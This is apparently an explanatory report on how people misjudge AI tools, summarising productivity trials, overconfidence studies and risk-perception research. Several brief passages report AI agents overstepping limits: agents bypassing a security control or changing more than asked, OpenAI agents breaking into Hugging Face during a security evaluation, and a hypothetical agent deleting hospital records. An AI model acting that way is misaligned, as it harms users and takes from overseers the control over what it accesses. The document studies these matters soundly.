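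People who work with agents regularly seem fairly forgiving of their failures. Mittal and colleagues had participants read about types of failure and rate how serious each one was and how likely they would be to delegate to an agent again. On a five-point scale, people who had experienced a type of failure rated it 0.6 points less serious than people who considered it plausible but hadn't experienced it. They also rated themselves 0.87 points more likely to delegate again.

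Mittal and colleagues compare this to the description-experience gap, the finding that people tend to give rare events less weight when they learn the odds from experience than when they are told them. The comparison is loose, since many of these failures weren't rare. People said they had experienced the failure in 187 of the 365 ratings.

Another explanation is that experienced users know what to do when something goes wrong. One participant described an agent that had changed more than it was supposed to. They inspected and discarded the changes, redid the fix themselves, and made a habit of reviewing every change before accepting it. They called the failure only slightly serious and were somewhat likely to delegate again. Participants who had experienced a failure more often suggested clearer instructions or checking the work by hand, while those who had only imagined one more often suggested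 restricting what the agent may do.

Some failures put people off much more than others. People's average willingness to delegate again after an agent bypassed a security control was only 2.14 out of 5. Just 5 of the 17 people who rated this failure had experienced it, so most were imagining how they would react.

Participants only rated what they would do, and the researchers didn't observe whether anyone delegated less after a real failure. People may also have compared a mild failure of their own with a worse one in the scenario. Above all, the participants were still using agents, most of them very often. Anyone who stopped using agents after one deleted their files is unlikely to have taken part, so the results probably understate how much failures deter people.

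## How well users judge what AI did for them

Someone who finishes a job with an AI tool can look up how long it took, but they have to guess how long it would have taken without the tool, and therefore how much time the tool saved. When METR tested experienced programmers in 2025, most of them guessed wrong about whether AI was saving them time.

### Developers who felt faster and were slower

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which METR paid 16 developers $150 an hour to do their usual work on open-source software. On average, the developers had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects had over a million lines of code.

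Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned, by a simulated coin flip, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool, or none if they thought AI wouldn't help. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They logged their time on each task and usually recorded their screens. At the end, they estimated how much AI had changed their times.

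Participants in METR's study completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with AI forbidden. METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result.

| | Change in time when AI is allowed | Time for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
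| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 119 minutes |

Doing the work moved the developers' estimate four points towards the truth and left it 39 points away.

The measured result needs some explanation, because no developer did the same task twice. By chance, the tasks with AI allowed were slightly longer, so a simple comparison of averages exaggerates the slowdown, at 34%. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with the equation

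log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

where T is the time a task took, F is the developer's own forecast of the time without AI, and AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 if not. The term ε is variation that the equation leaves unexplained. The effect of AI, as a percentage, is e^β − 1, so a 19% slowdown corresponds to a β of about 0.17.

With only 246 tasks, the true slowdown could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%. It is much more certain that the developers misjudged AI's effect, because even if AI slowed them by only 2%, an estimate of a 20% saving would be 22 points off.

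The developers knew how long each task had taken. On tasks with usable screen recordings, their own logs showed a slowdown of 24% and the recordings showed 25%. But they misjudged how long the same tasks would have taken without AI.

AI may also have led developers to do more on each task than they had planned. When they could use it, they wrote 47% more code for each hour the work was forecast to take, although chance could explain that difference and longer code isn't necessarily better. But developers who said AI had expanded their tasks were slowed down less than the others, which is the opposite of what one would expect if extra work had caused the slowdown.

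These developers were also hard for AI to help. They knew their code well, worked to high standards and were slowed most on the kinds of task they knew best. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) found in *How much does AI impact development speed?* that AI made 96 Google engineers about 21% faster at a complex task, though with a wide margin of error. Becker and colleagues say their result is compatible with large time savings on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

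The slowdown also doesn't show that the models couldn't program. In preliminary tests on several of these projects, Claude 3.7 Sonnet agents working alone could often write the core of a solution, but they left out tests and documentation that the projects required. A developer can be right that a model is capable and still lose time by using it, if finishing and checking its work takes longer than writing the code from scratch.

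### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. In February, METR (2026) reported results from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

| | Change in time when AI is allowed | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment (16 developers) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second experiment, returning developers (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
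| Second experiment, new developers (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates suggest that AI saves time, though neither rules out a small slowdown. METR thinks the real saving is probably larger, because the people and tasks that AI helps most were missing. Some developers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

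An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI. AI saves 5 minutes each on 60 of them and 50 minutes each on the other 40, an average of 23 minutes. If the developer holds back 20 of the 40 tasks on which AI saves the most, the average saving on the remaining 80 is about 16 minutes.

METR's argument depends on developers knowing which tasks AI helps with most. The first experiment supports this assumption, even though developers' average forecast of how much time AI would save was far too high. AI did not slow them down on tasks where they had forecast a saving of at least a third. On other tasks, the smaller the saving they had forecast, the more it slowed them down.

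Agents also made time harder to measure, since developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. Some people were less likely to finish a task once they learned they would have to do it without AI, and one of them finished none of those tasks.

METR concludes that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more. The 19% slowdown is therefore a poor guide to current tools, but it is still good evidence that skilled people can misjudge a tool after many hours of using it.

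### What people reported in 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison between belief and measurement with newer tools. In May, METR (2026) knew of only one study, its own 2025 trial, that had both survey answers and field experiment results for the same people on the same measure. So no study of programmers at work has turned up in which the survey answers and the measured results agree.

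For its May report, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and company founders. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked how much more value they produced, the median answers were only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording.

A user can truthfully report that AI made a job much faster and that it helped only a little. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in 20 minutes that would have taken five hours by hand. AI made that job 15 times as fast, but without AI the researcher would have skipped the chart, and may have lost very little. People who count the hours such jobs would have taken by hand as time saved will overestimate how much AI helped them.

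The answers on value are also questionable. METR designed two of the questions to have consistent answers. Someone who says they would need two months without AI to match last month's work should also say they would have produced about half its value without AI. But the answers differed noticeably. METR also looked closely at seven respondents who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

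METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR leans towards thinking its staff lowered their estimates because they knew about the 2025 result, though they may have lowered them too far, or AI may help less with their work. About 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so those who did may have been unusually interested in AI.

Records of what an agent did are more reliable than memory, but they don't show what would have happened without it. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) covers 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members working with Claude Code. An AI model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer, and these estimates came to about 1.5 to 13 times the time people actually spent. METR treats these figures as a loose upper limit on the real gain. Epoch AI similarly warns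 about its own estimates for code in the Codex project, since some of that code might have been too much work to write without AI.

### Small tasks that AI barely speeds up

Programmers may misjudge their tasks because the tasks are long and varied, but people also misjudge tasks that take a minute or two. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 2,691 participants in total, using 24 tasks such as adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling mistake or writing a thank-you message. The AI was a GPT-4o chatbot built into the survey page.

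In the main study, 600 people predicted how much time and mental effort the tasks would take with and without AI. Another 1,001 people did the tasks, either with the chatbot or alone, by random assignment.

| | Without AI | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted time | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Actual time | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| Predicted effort (7-point scale) | 2.66 | 1.76 | 0.90 |
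| Actual effort (7-point scale) | 2.36 | 1.74 | 0.62 |

People expected AI to save more than seven times as much time as it did, and the small actual saving could be due to chance. On the easier half of the tasks, AI made people 10 seconds slower. They predicted fairly well how long they would take alone but misjudged how long they would take with AI. Writing the prompt took about 49 seconds, more than half of the total time, so a faster or more capable model would remove only part of the delay.

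The comparison leaves out one benefit of AI, fewer wrong or poor answers, because the researchers removed those answers before comparing times. Such answers made up 4.7% of the answers from people working alone and 2.3% of those from people with AI. Someone who uses a chatbot to avoid mistakes may be getting what they want from it, even if it saves no time.

In another study, participants who could choose whether to use a chatbot used it on 47% of tasks, while people who were only asked how they would prefer to do the tasks chose AI for 33%. The chat window was right below the answer box, and some participants said they had used it out of curiosity or to check an answer, so the difference may be smaller when opening a chatbot takes more effort.

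A third study, with 592 people, tested whether a little practice would correct the error. Participants first did two tasks with AI, did two alone, or filled in a personality questionnaire. They then chose whether to use AI on two easy tasks. Those who had started with AI used it on 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. They were also less inclined to agree that the tasks were faster to do alone, though participants generally agreed. Two tasks are very little practice, and people who had done both with AI had nothing to compare them with, so the result is weak evidence about what people would learn from months of use.

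### Scores on a reasoning test

People can misjudge the quality of their work with AI as well as the time it takes. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 Americans answered 20 logic questions from the admission test for American law schools. They had to consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, at least once on each question.

| | Average score out of 20 |
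|---|---|
| Forecast of own score without AI | 11.6 |
| Forecast of own score with ChatGPT | 16.0 |
| Estimate after the test | 16.5 |
| Actual score with ChatGPT | 13.0 |
| Earlier participants without AI | about 10 |

Participants overestimated their scores by about 3.5 points, and taking the test made them slightly more optimistic. They were much closer about the benefit of AI, expecting ChatGPT to add 4.3 points when it added about three compared with earlier participants who worked without it. Much of their error was in how well they expected to do with or without AI, since they also expected to score higher without it than the earlier participants had.

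Comparing people with an earlier group is risky because the two groups may differ in other ways. In a second experiment, the same researchers divided 452 people into a group with AI and a group without, and offered them a bonus for accurately estimating their own scores (Dolan, 2025, *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*). People with AI again scored higher and overestimated themselves. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), which summarises both experiments, puts the average overestimate at about four points. The bonus makes it unlikely that people didn't bother to think about their scores.

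People overestimate themselves without AI too, especially when they do badly, and the unaided group showed this pattern. According to the researchers, the pattern disappeared among people with AI, who overestimated by similar amounts whatever their score. The averages in the first experiment fit this less well. The lowest scorers overestimated by 4.5 answers (they got 10.8 right and guessed 15.3), while the highest overestimated by 1.7 (they got 16 right and guessed 17.7). Such a difference can arise even if both groups judge themselves equally well, because bad luck lowers some people's scores without lowering their estimates, and someone who scores 16 out of 20 can't overestimate by more than four. The researchers based their conclusion on a statistical model that tries to separate these effects.

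Besides getting the total wrong, people didn't know which answers to doubt. According to Dolan, their confidence was high whether an answer was right or wrong. Most of them pasted the question into ChatGPT and accepted its answer. But the whole group scored lower on average than ChatGPT did by itself, so some people must have overruled it when it was right.

### Ratings that follow the advertising

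People's opinions of a model can also depend on what they heard about it beforehand. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 people one of six models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4. Participants first saw a web page introducing the model. The page was accurate for a third of them, described a stronger model for another third and described a weaker one for the rest. Everyone then used their assigned model to reproduce an image, write a message to an employer and invent funny acronyms.

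Before starting, people who had read about a stronger model rated their model's intelligence 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for people who had read about a weaker one. After three tasks, the two groups' ratings had moved towards each other but still differed. The model's true strength made a reliable difference to the quality of what people produced, but the description did not.

Morabito and colleagues then examined which factors were associated with changes in people's opinions. One measure of opinion covered usefulness and ease of use, and the other covered intelligence. The figures below show how many standard deviations an opinion changed for each standard deviation of the factor on the left.

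| | Usefulness and ease | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Model met the person's expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Person became more confident in the tasks | 0.47 | 0.36 |

The two figures for quality are small enough to be chance, but quality may still have influenced people's opinions, because noisy scores can hide a real link. GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores agreed only weakly with those of human raters, who agreed just as weakly with one another. It is also unsurprising that people who said a model had exceeded their expectations then raised their opinion of it, since the two questions are so similar.

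The experiment is better evidence that a description can still influence people after they have some first-hand experience. It influenced people who used chatbots often about as much as people who rarely did. But the session covered only three tasks, and the description had the most effect on inventing acronyms, where nobody can say for certain which answer is best. That task came last, so the researchers can't tell whether the larger effect was due to the task or its position.

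### Where the errors come from

The simplest explanation for the errors about time is that easier work feels quicker. In the main study by Yu and colleagues, AI clearly reduced the effort people reported but hardly reduced the time they took. One developer in METR's study said that working with AI "felt like less effort", and another said he hadn't really thought about some of the problems. A third noticed no difference. People who judge time by how tired they feel will overestimate how much time AI saves them.

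People may also forget the time they spend waiting for an AI and correcting it, but this explains at most part of the error in METR's study. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the agent's suggestions, and one wasted at least an hour on a task before giving up on AI and doing it himself. But in the screen recordings, reviewing and tidying up the AI's work took only about 9% of their time, and waiting for it another 4%. Together that is about 15 minutes of a 119-minute task, so a developer who forgot all of it would still remember spending about 104 minutes, not 80.

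A likelier cause of misjudging quality is that fluent writing looks correct. Someone who struggles with a logic puzzle has reason to doubt their answer. A chatbot's clear explanation removes the struggle, but the answer may still be wrong. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) cites older research in which students became overconfident about material that felt easy to take in. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* adds that people used to be able to judge their skill by what they produced. With AI, a beginner can hand in work that looks like an expert's.

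All of these errors would be easier to notice if people could see the same job done without AI. The developers in METR's study came closer to this than most users do, because they did similar tasks with and without AI within a few weeks and logged their time on each. But logging their time wasn't enough to correct their impressions. They would also have had to compare the two sets of times and allow for differences between the tasks.

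It can still be reasonable to keep using a tool that saves no time. After the first METR trial, 69% of the developers continued to use Cursor, and Becker and colleagues doubt that a mistake about speed was the only reason. Some may have been happy to work a little more slowly because the work was easier. If they say that AI helps them a lot, that may be true, but a listener who takes it as a claim about speed will be misled.

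## What everyday use reveals about risk

A person can test whether AI saves time by doing similar jobs with and without it. It is much harder for that person to test whether AI is dangerous, because many of the possible harms are rare or fall on strangers, and some would come from systems the public has not used.

### Harms that a user can and can't see

False answers are the easiest harm to observe if the user knows the subject. A nurse who asks a chatbot about a drug she gives every day will probably catch a wrong dose. She is less likely to catch a mistake about tax law, where she needs more help.

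Dependence on AI is harder to notice because it develops slowly. Someone may discover it only when the internet goes down and they struggle with a letter they would once have written in ten minutes. Even then, they can't know how well they would write if they had never used AI.

People can also see some of AI's effects on their own work. A translator knows how many of her jobs now consist of correcting a chatbot's draft, and what clients pay for them. But she never hears from clients who decided not to hire a translator. If her income falls, she may not be able to tell how much of the fall is due to AI.

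Other harms are nearly invisible to users. Someone who receives a convincing fraudulent email usually can't tell whether a person or an AI wrote it. A person can become very good at spotting false answers through years of daily use and still learn nothing about whether a stranger is using AI to plan an attack.

### How people learn about rare events

People give rare events less weight when they learn the odds from experience than when they read a description of them, a pattern called the description-experience gap. This could lead users of AI tools to underestimate rare harms.

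Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, had students in Haifa choose between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble is slightly worse, since it loses 3.2 points on average. Twenty-five students read the odds. Another 25 saw only two buttons, one for each option, and each press showed one possible outcome. They could press as often as they liked before making a single choice for real money.

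| How students learned the odds | Took the certain loss | Took the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Read a description | 64% | 36% |
| Pressed the buttons | 28% | 72% |

Many of the students pressed the buttons too few times to reliably see rare outcomes. Across the study's six problems, the median student pressed about 15 times in total, or roughly seven times for each option. An outcome with a 10% chance will not appear in seven presses 48% of the time (0.9^7). All 12 students who saw the large loss less often than its odds predicted took the gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who saw it at least as often as predicted.

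Students also relied more on their most recent results. The second half of each student's presses predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half. A rare outcome is unlikely to be among the latest few results, so this habit also makes people neglect it.

Small samples can make users of the same AI tool disagree about its risk even if they all count correctly. Suppose a tool makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 uses and each person uses it 100 times. About 90% of them will never see the mistake. The rest will see it at least once, which suggests a rate of at least 1%, or ten times the true rate. Most users will therefore underestimate the risk, and a few will greatly overestimate it.

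Later research found a smaller gap on average. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. Depending on the measure, choices differed by 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, compared with 36 points in the problem above. The gap was about 20 points when one option was safe, and much smaller when both were risky.

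If this carries over to AI, the gap should matter more when someone decides whether to give an agent access to their files than when they choose between two agents. But the experiments used small sums of money (the loss of 32 points was worth 64 cents), so it is uncertain how well they predict decisions about serious harm.

Wulff and colleagues found that small samples were the largest cause of the description-experience gap. When people decided for themselves how long to sample, they missed at least one possible outcome in 36% of trials. Some of the gap remained when the researchers largely removed this problem. However, in *The reversed description-experience gap*, Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues found the opposite pattern after controlling for biases in what people had sampled. Psychologists therefore disagree about how people weigh a rare event that they have seen as often as its probability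 predicts. This disagreement hardly matters for the rarest AI harms, because almost nobody will have seen one.

The experiments also don't show whether non-users worry too much. Students who read the odds learned exactly how likely the large loss was, but a newspaper reader may learn that a chatbot gave someone dangerous advice without learning how many millions of answers it gave that day.

### What 300 harmless uses can rule out

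Surgeons face a similar problem when they have performed an operation many times without a disaster. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended a formula for them in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If something hasn't happened in *n* cases, and *n* is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/*n*.

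The rule follows from the chance of a clean record. If each use of an AI tool has a probability *p* of causing serious harm, and the uses are independent, the chance of *n* harmless uses in a row is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the rate at which such a record would be only 5% likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Uses without serious harm | Upper limit on the rate per use |
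|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | about one in a million |

Someone who has used a chatbot 300 times without serious harm can't rule out a rate of serious harm just under 1% per use. To lower that limit to one in a million, they would need to ask 50 questions a day for about 164 years without serious harm.

The true rate could be far below this limit. Estimating it requires other information, such as test results or reports from other users. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for including such information from the start, because formulas that assume no prior knowledge can disagree. For example, after 300 harmless uses, a common formula that initially treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely gives an average estimate of 1 in 302. Another, the Jeffreys prior, gives 1 in 602.

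*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* also warns that using the upper limit in later decisions to be cautious can backfire. By that method, a pocket calculator with 300 harmless uses would be assigned the same 1% risk as a chatbot after the same number of harmless uses.

The arithmetic also assumes that every use carries the same risk and that the user would notice the harm. A user learns almost nothing from three hundred recipe requests about the danger of giving an agent access to a bank account. A user also would not immediately notice if a tool had exposed their medical records.

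A rate of harm too low for any user to detect can still affect many people. Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users, more than the 1 billion that OpenAI reported for ChatGPT in August 2026, and seriously harms one user in a million each week. It would harm 1,200 people a week, or about 62,000 a year. But someone who used it every week for ten years would have about a 1 in 1,900 chance of being harmed. If that person had 150 friends who also used it every week, the chance that it harmed any of them within a year would be less than 1%.

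Nearly every user could therefore truthfully report that neither they nor anyone they know has been harmed, even if the chatbot has harmed a few people. Those harms wouldn't make it a bad product, since it might help many more, for example by persuading them to see a doctor in time. Comparing the two numbers would require records from a very large group of users, including people who hadn't complained.

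### Abilities that a product hides

Users can't see some dangerous abilities because companies block them. For example, the public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cyber requests. If it refuses to break into a company's network, the user learns something about its safeguards but very little about whether it could break in.

A chatbot's refusal to help with an attack doesn't show whether the model could carry it out. Suppose a person thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can carry out a certain attack, and expects a public chatbot to refuse such a request 99% of the time whether or not the model can do it. By Bayes' rule, the probability is still 50% after a refusal. Companies have more reason to block requests that the model can fulfill than ones it can't, but they also block requests because the answers would be illegal or embarrassing.

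A refusal is better evidence about what a malicious stranger could get from an ordinary account than about what the model is able to do. Safeguards reduce the risk from such strangers as long as nobody finds a way around them, but one polite request doesn't test whether someone could. A person with no bad intentions and no expertise in computer security is poorly placed to find out. Researchers who test the model with its safeguards switched off can learn much more about its abilities.

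Users also can't observe unreleased systems or what those systems do in internal tests. During a security evaluation in July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Whether familiar technologies seem safer

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied why people fear some technologies more than others. In Fischhoff's 1978 questionnaire study, people judged the risks and benefits of various hazards and rated qualities such as how familiar or controllable each was. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein review this and later work in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*. They report that familiarity is one of several qualities that seem to influence how people weigh a technology's risks against its benefits.

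Although X-rays and nuclear power both involve radiation, people in these studies saw X-rays as more familiar and less risky. This fits the common idea that people fear a hazard less once they know it, but familiarity may not be the reason. People also dreaded X-rays less and thought them less likely to kill or cause a catastrophe.

*Rating the Risks* gives good reason to doubt that familiarity is the main influence on how risky people think a technology is. Members of the League of Women Voters and students rated 30 activities and technologies. Four factors other than familiarity predicted the two groups' risk ratings almost perfectly: how much people dreaded each hazard, how likely they thought a mishap was to be fatal, and how many deaths they expected in a normal year and in a disastrous one. According to *What makes risk acceptable* (2016), which revisited a 1978 study, dread has even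 more influence now than it did then.

Feeling at ease with a hazard doesn't make it safe. In *Rating the Risks*, experts considered X-rays, electric power and swimming more dangerous than laypeople did, and nuclear power much less dangerous. The experts' ratings closely followed the number of deaths each hazard caused in a year. Annual deaths are a sensible measure for swimming, which kills people every year, but they are of little use for a technology whose worst accident hasn't happened.

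Evidence from AI gives only limited support to the idea that familiarity reduces fear, since worry didn't fall steadily with use in Gallup's American results. One explanation is that using a chatbot may not make people familiar with the dangers they have in mind. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes every day may still fear an AI that controls weapons.

The older research also compared hazards rather than people. It found that people who rate both X-rays and nuclear power tend to see X-rays as less risky. This doesn't imply that someone who has had 20 X-rays fears them less than someone who has had none. A survey of AI users would have to show that kind of difference, between people with more and less experience.

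A single event can also alarm people about a familiar technology. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant caused no immediate deaths, yet it greatly affected the whole nuclear industry. Slovic and colleagues suggest that accidents matter partly because people take them as signs of possible future trouble. An AI incident that hurts nobody could matter for the same reason, and most users would learn about it from the news.

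### What people who work on AI believe

AI experts have much more experience with AI than most people, but their opinions don't clearly show what that experience teaches about risk. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2025, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of American adults. But in 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", whose title suggests they were worried about how fast the most advanced AI was developing.

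The survey and the letter don't necessarily conflict. An engineer could think AI has a 90% chance of doing great good and a 10% chance of causing a disaster. She would count as an optimist in Pew's survey but could still sign a letter about the pace of development because she considers a 10% chance of disaster far too high.

The two groups also formed differently. Pew found its experts through AI conferences and asked them all the same questions, so its results include experts who were indifferent or undecided, whereas a letter attracts people who agree with it. Nobody can calculate what share of employees agreed with the letter without knowing how many saw it and declined to sign, and some who declined may have agreed but feared for their jobs.

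Neither group's views show how using AI affects someone's beliefs. Pew's experts chose careers in AI, perhaps because they already thought it would do good, and many earn their living from it. They also know more about how it works than an ordinary user who spends as many hours with a chatbot. Company employees may have seen unreleased models, internal test results and disagreements among managers, so one who became more worried may have done so after reading a report on a failed safety test, with little influence from using a chatbot.

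To isolate the effect of use, a company could give a new model to a random half of its staff a few months before the rest, and ask everyone about risk at the start and end of that period. It would have to keep other information the same for both halves. Even then, the results might not apply to people outside the industry.

The employees' opinions still deserve attention because some employees can observe risks that the public can't, such as risky behaviour in an unreleased model. Outsiders could judge their warnings more easily if the employees could describe what they had seen, or if independent testers had access to the same systems.

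### "It fails at simple things, so it isn't dangerous"

Someone who has watched a chatbot fail a question about a car wash may find it hard to believe that AI could threaten anybody. This doubt is partly justified, because many dangerous projects require a long series of steps, and unreliable systems are bad at those. If an attack takes 20 steps and an AI gets each one right 90% of the time, it will complete the attack in only about 12% of attempts (0.9^20). Its mistakes may also alert the people it is attacking.

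An AI tool that usually fails can still be useful to an attacker who can try again. If each attempt has a one-in-eight chance of success, attempts are independent, and nobody notices the failures, 20 attempts give about a 93% chance of at least one success. Reliability matters less to an attacker who needs to get into any one of a thousand companies than to someone who wants an assistant to book the right flight.

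Another problem with the argument is that AI's ability is uneven. A model can be poor at everyday common sense and still be good at finding faults in software.

Failing at simple things can also be dangerous. An agent that misreads an instruction and deletes a hospital's records does harm because it is unreliable. The more work people give such a system, the more its simple mistakes matter. A sceptic who thinks AI is incompetent therefore has a good reason to worry about companies that use it anyway.

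An AI system's failures are better evidence for a narrow conclusion about risk than for a broad one. Skilled testers might give the best available system many attempts at a specific dangerous task, with good tools and its safeguards off. If it keeps failing at an essential step, that is good evidence that it can't yet do the task alone. It might still help a person who can do that step themselves.

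### "It astonished me, so catastrophe is near"

Someone who expected an agent to fail, then saw it correctly finish a weekend's worth of programming in half an hour, has good reason to change their mind about what AI can do. Some of the same skills are useful for causing harm. For example, an agent that can find and repair a security flaw can do much of the work an attacker would need.

Ability is only one of the conditions for a catastrophe, though. Suppose a disaster happens only if AI is able to cause it, a person or system tries to cause it, and the defences fail. Someone puts the chances at 20%, 50% and 20%, each conditional on the ones before it, and multiplies them to get 2%. After using an agent that astonishes them, they raise the first chance to 60% and leave the others unchanged, so their overall estimate rises to 6%.

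In this invented case, the person should become three times as worried but still think the disaster unlikely. The increase could be larger, because a more capable AI might also tempt more people to misuse it and be harder to defend against. But the person can't estimate these other chances from the agent's programming work. That requires knowing who has access to such systems, how well companies control them and how quickly defenders can respond.

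How much an AI tool surprises someone also depends on what they expected. A person who last tried AI in 2024 may be amazed by an agent in 2026 that a daily user finds unremarkable. Their amazement is a good sign that their beliefs were out of date, but because it reflects two years of progress at once, they can't tell from it whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

Calling a dangerous capability "near" is also a claim about time, which one demonstration can't support. Estimating when AI might gain that capability requires results on related tasks from models released at different dates, and some idea of how much harder the dangerous task is.

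## Whether experienced users judge AI more accurately, and how to test a tool fairly

Frequent use of AI can change someone's opinion of it without making that opinion more accurate. To find out whether experience makes people better judges, researchers have to ask people to predict what an AI will do and check whether experienced users' predictions are more accurate, which very few studies do.

### Predictions checked against the AI's choices

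In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) asked people to make economic decisions, such as how much risk to take or how long to wait for a larger payment. Participants then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user and earned a bonus if they came close to its average choice.

In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Each person also tended to expect the model to choose as they had. He and colleagues describe a prediction as

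predicted AI choice = ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average human choice + r × AI bias

where the bias is the AI's choice minus the average human choice. The number ρ measures how much people project their own preferences onto the AI, and r measures how much of its bias they foresee. Someone who predicts perfectly has a ρ of 0 and an r of 1.

Suppose people would on average put $50 of $100 into a risky investment, and the AI would put in $80. A cautious person who would invest $20, with a ρ of 0.4 and an r of 0.3, predicts that the AI will invest $47 (0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 50 + 0.3 × 30). A bold person with the same ρ and r who would invest $80 predicts $71, which is $24 more.

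He et al. found no evidence that people with more experience of generative AI made more accurate predictions, or that they projected their own preferences onto it much less. This is the most direct evidence available, but it concerns what an AI would prefer, not what it can do. A person could be bad at guessing how GPT-4o would invest and still know well which spreadsheet tasks it will get wrong.

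According to MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024), participants were good at predicting which related questions another person would get right, but much worse at predicting this for a language model. Rambachan, who helped develop the idea of the human generalization function, said one reason could be that people have had far less practice with models, so they may improve as they use them more. He was suggesting a topic for further study, not reporting a result.

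Experienced users can also have a higher opinion of AI without any visible difference in behaviour. In *To Rely or Not to Rely* (2024), people who used language models more often rated ChatGPT's advice as more accurate and more helpful, but they didn't rely on it any more than others did. In a number-estimation task, people saw randomly assigned versions of the advice, so frequent users probably hadn't received better advice. The link between use and rated accuracy was weak, with a correlation of 0.14, so use accounts for about 2% of the variation in the ratings.

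### Recognising what an AI has made

Experience may help with a narrower judgement, telling AI writing from human writing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired people to read 300 articles and label each as human or AI. The majority vote of five frequent users was wrong about only one article, even though some of the AI text had been run through software meant to disguise it.

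A majority vote makes a group look better than its members. If five people are each right 93% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be wrong on only about one article in 300. Still, 93% would be very good for one person without special training.

*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) found that participants who said they used language models often were no better at recognising AI text than those who used them less. The two results are compatible if the useful experience is writing with AI, since people who use a chatbot for programming or recipes may never study its prose closely. Or the five readers may have been unusually good for some other reason.

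Experience may have changed which mistakes people make with images. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) tested analysts before and after a training course.

| Use of generative AI | Accuracy before training | Plausible range | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 68.4% | 60.5% to 76.1% | 2.9 points |
| Occasional | 73.0% | 65.7% to 80.7% | 6.0 points |
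| Frequent or daily | 72.4% | 67.4% to 77.5% | 7.2 points |

The ranges overlap so much that the differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance. But people who rarely used AI wrongly called 40.5% of the real photographs fake, compared with 18.5% for daily users. If half the images were real, and daily users were about as accurate as the combined group in the table, infrequent users correctly identified about 77% of the fakes and daily users about 63%. Daily users may simply have been more willing to believe that an image was real.

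Training most clearly helped the frequent users, since chance could explain the gains in the other two groups. Experience may make instruction more useful, although the ranges for these gains overlap too.

### Forecasts by experts, superforecasters and the public

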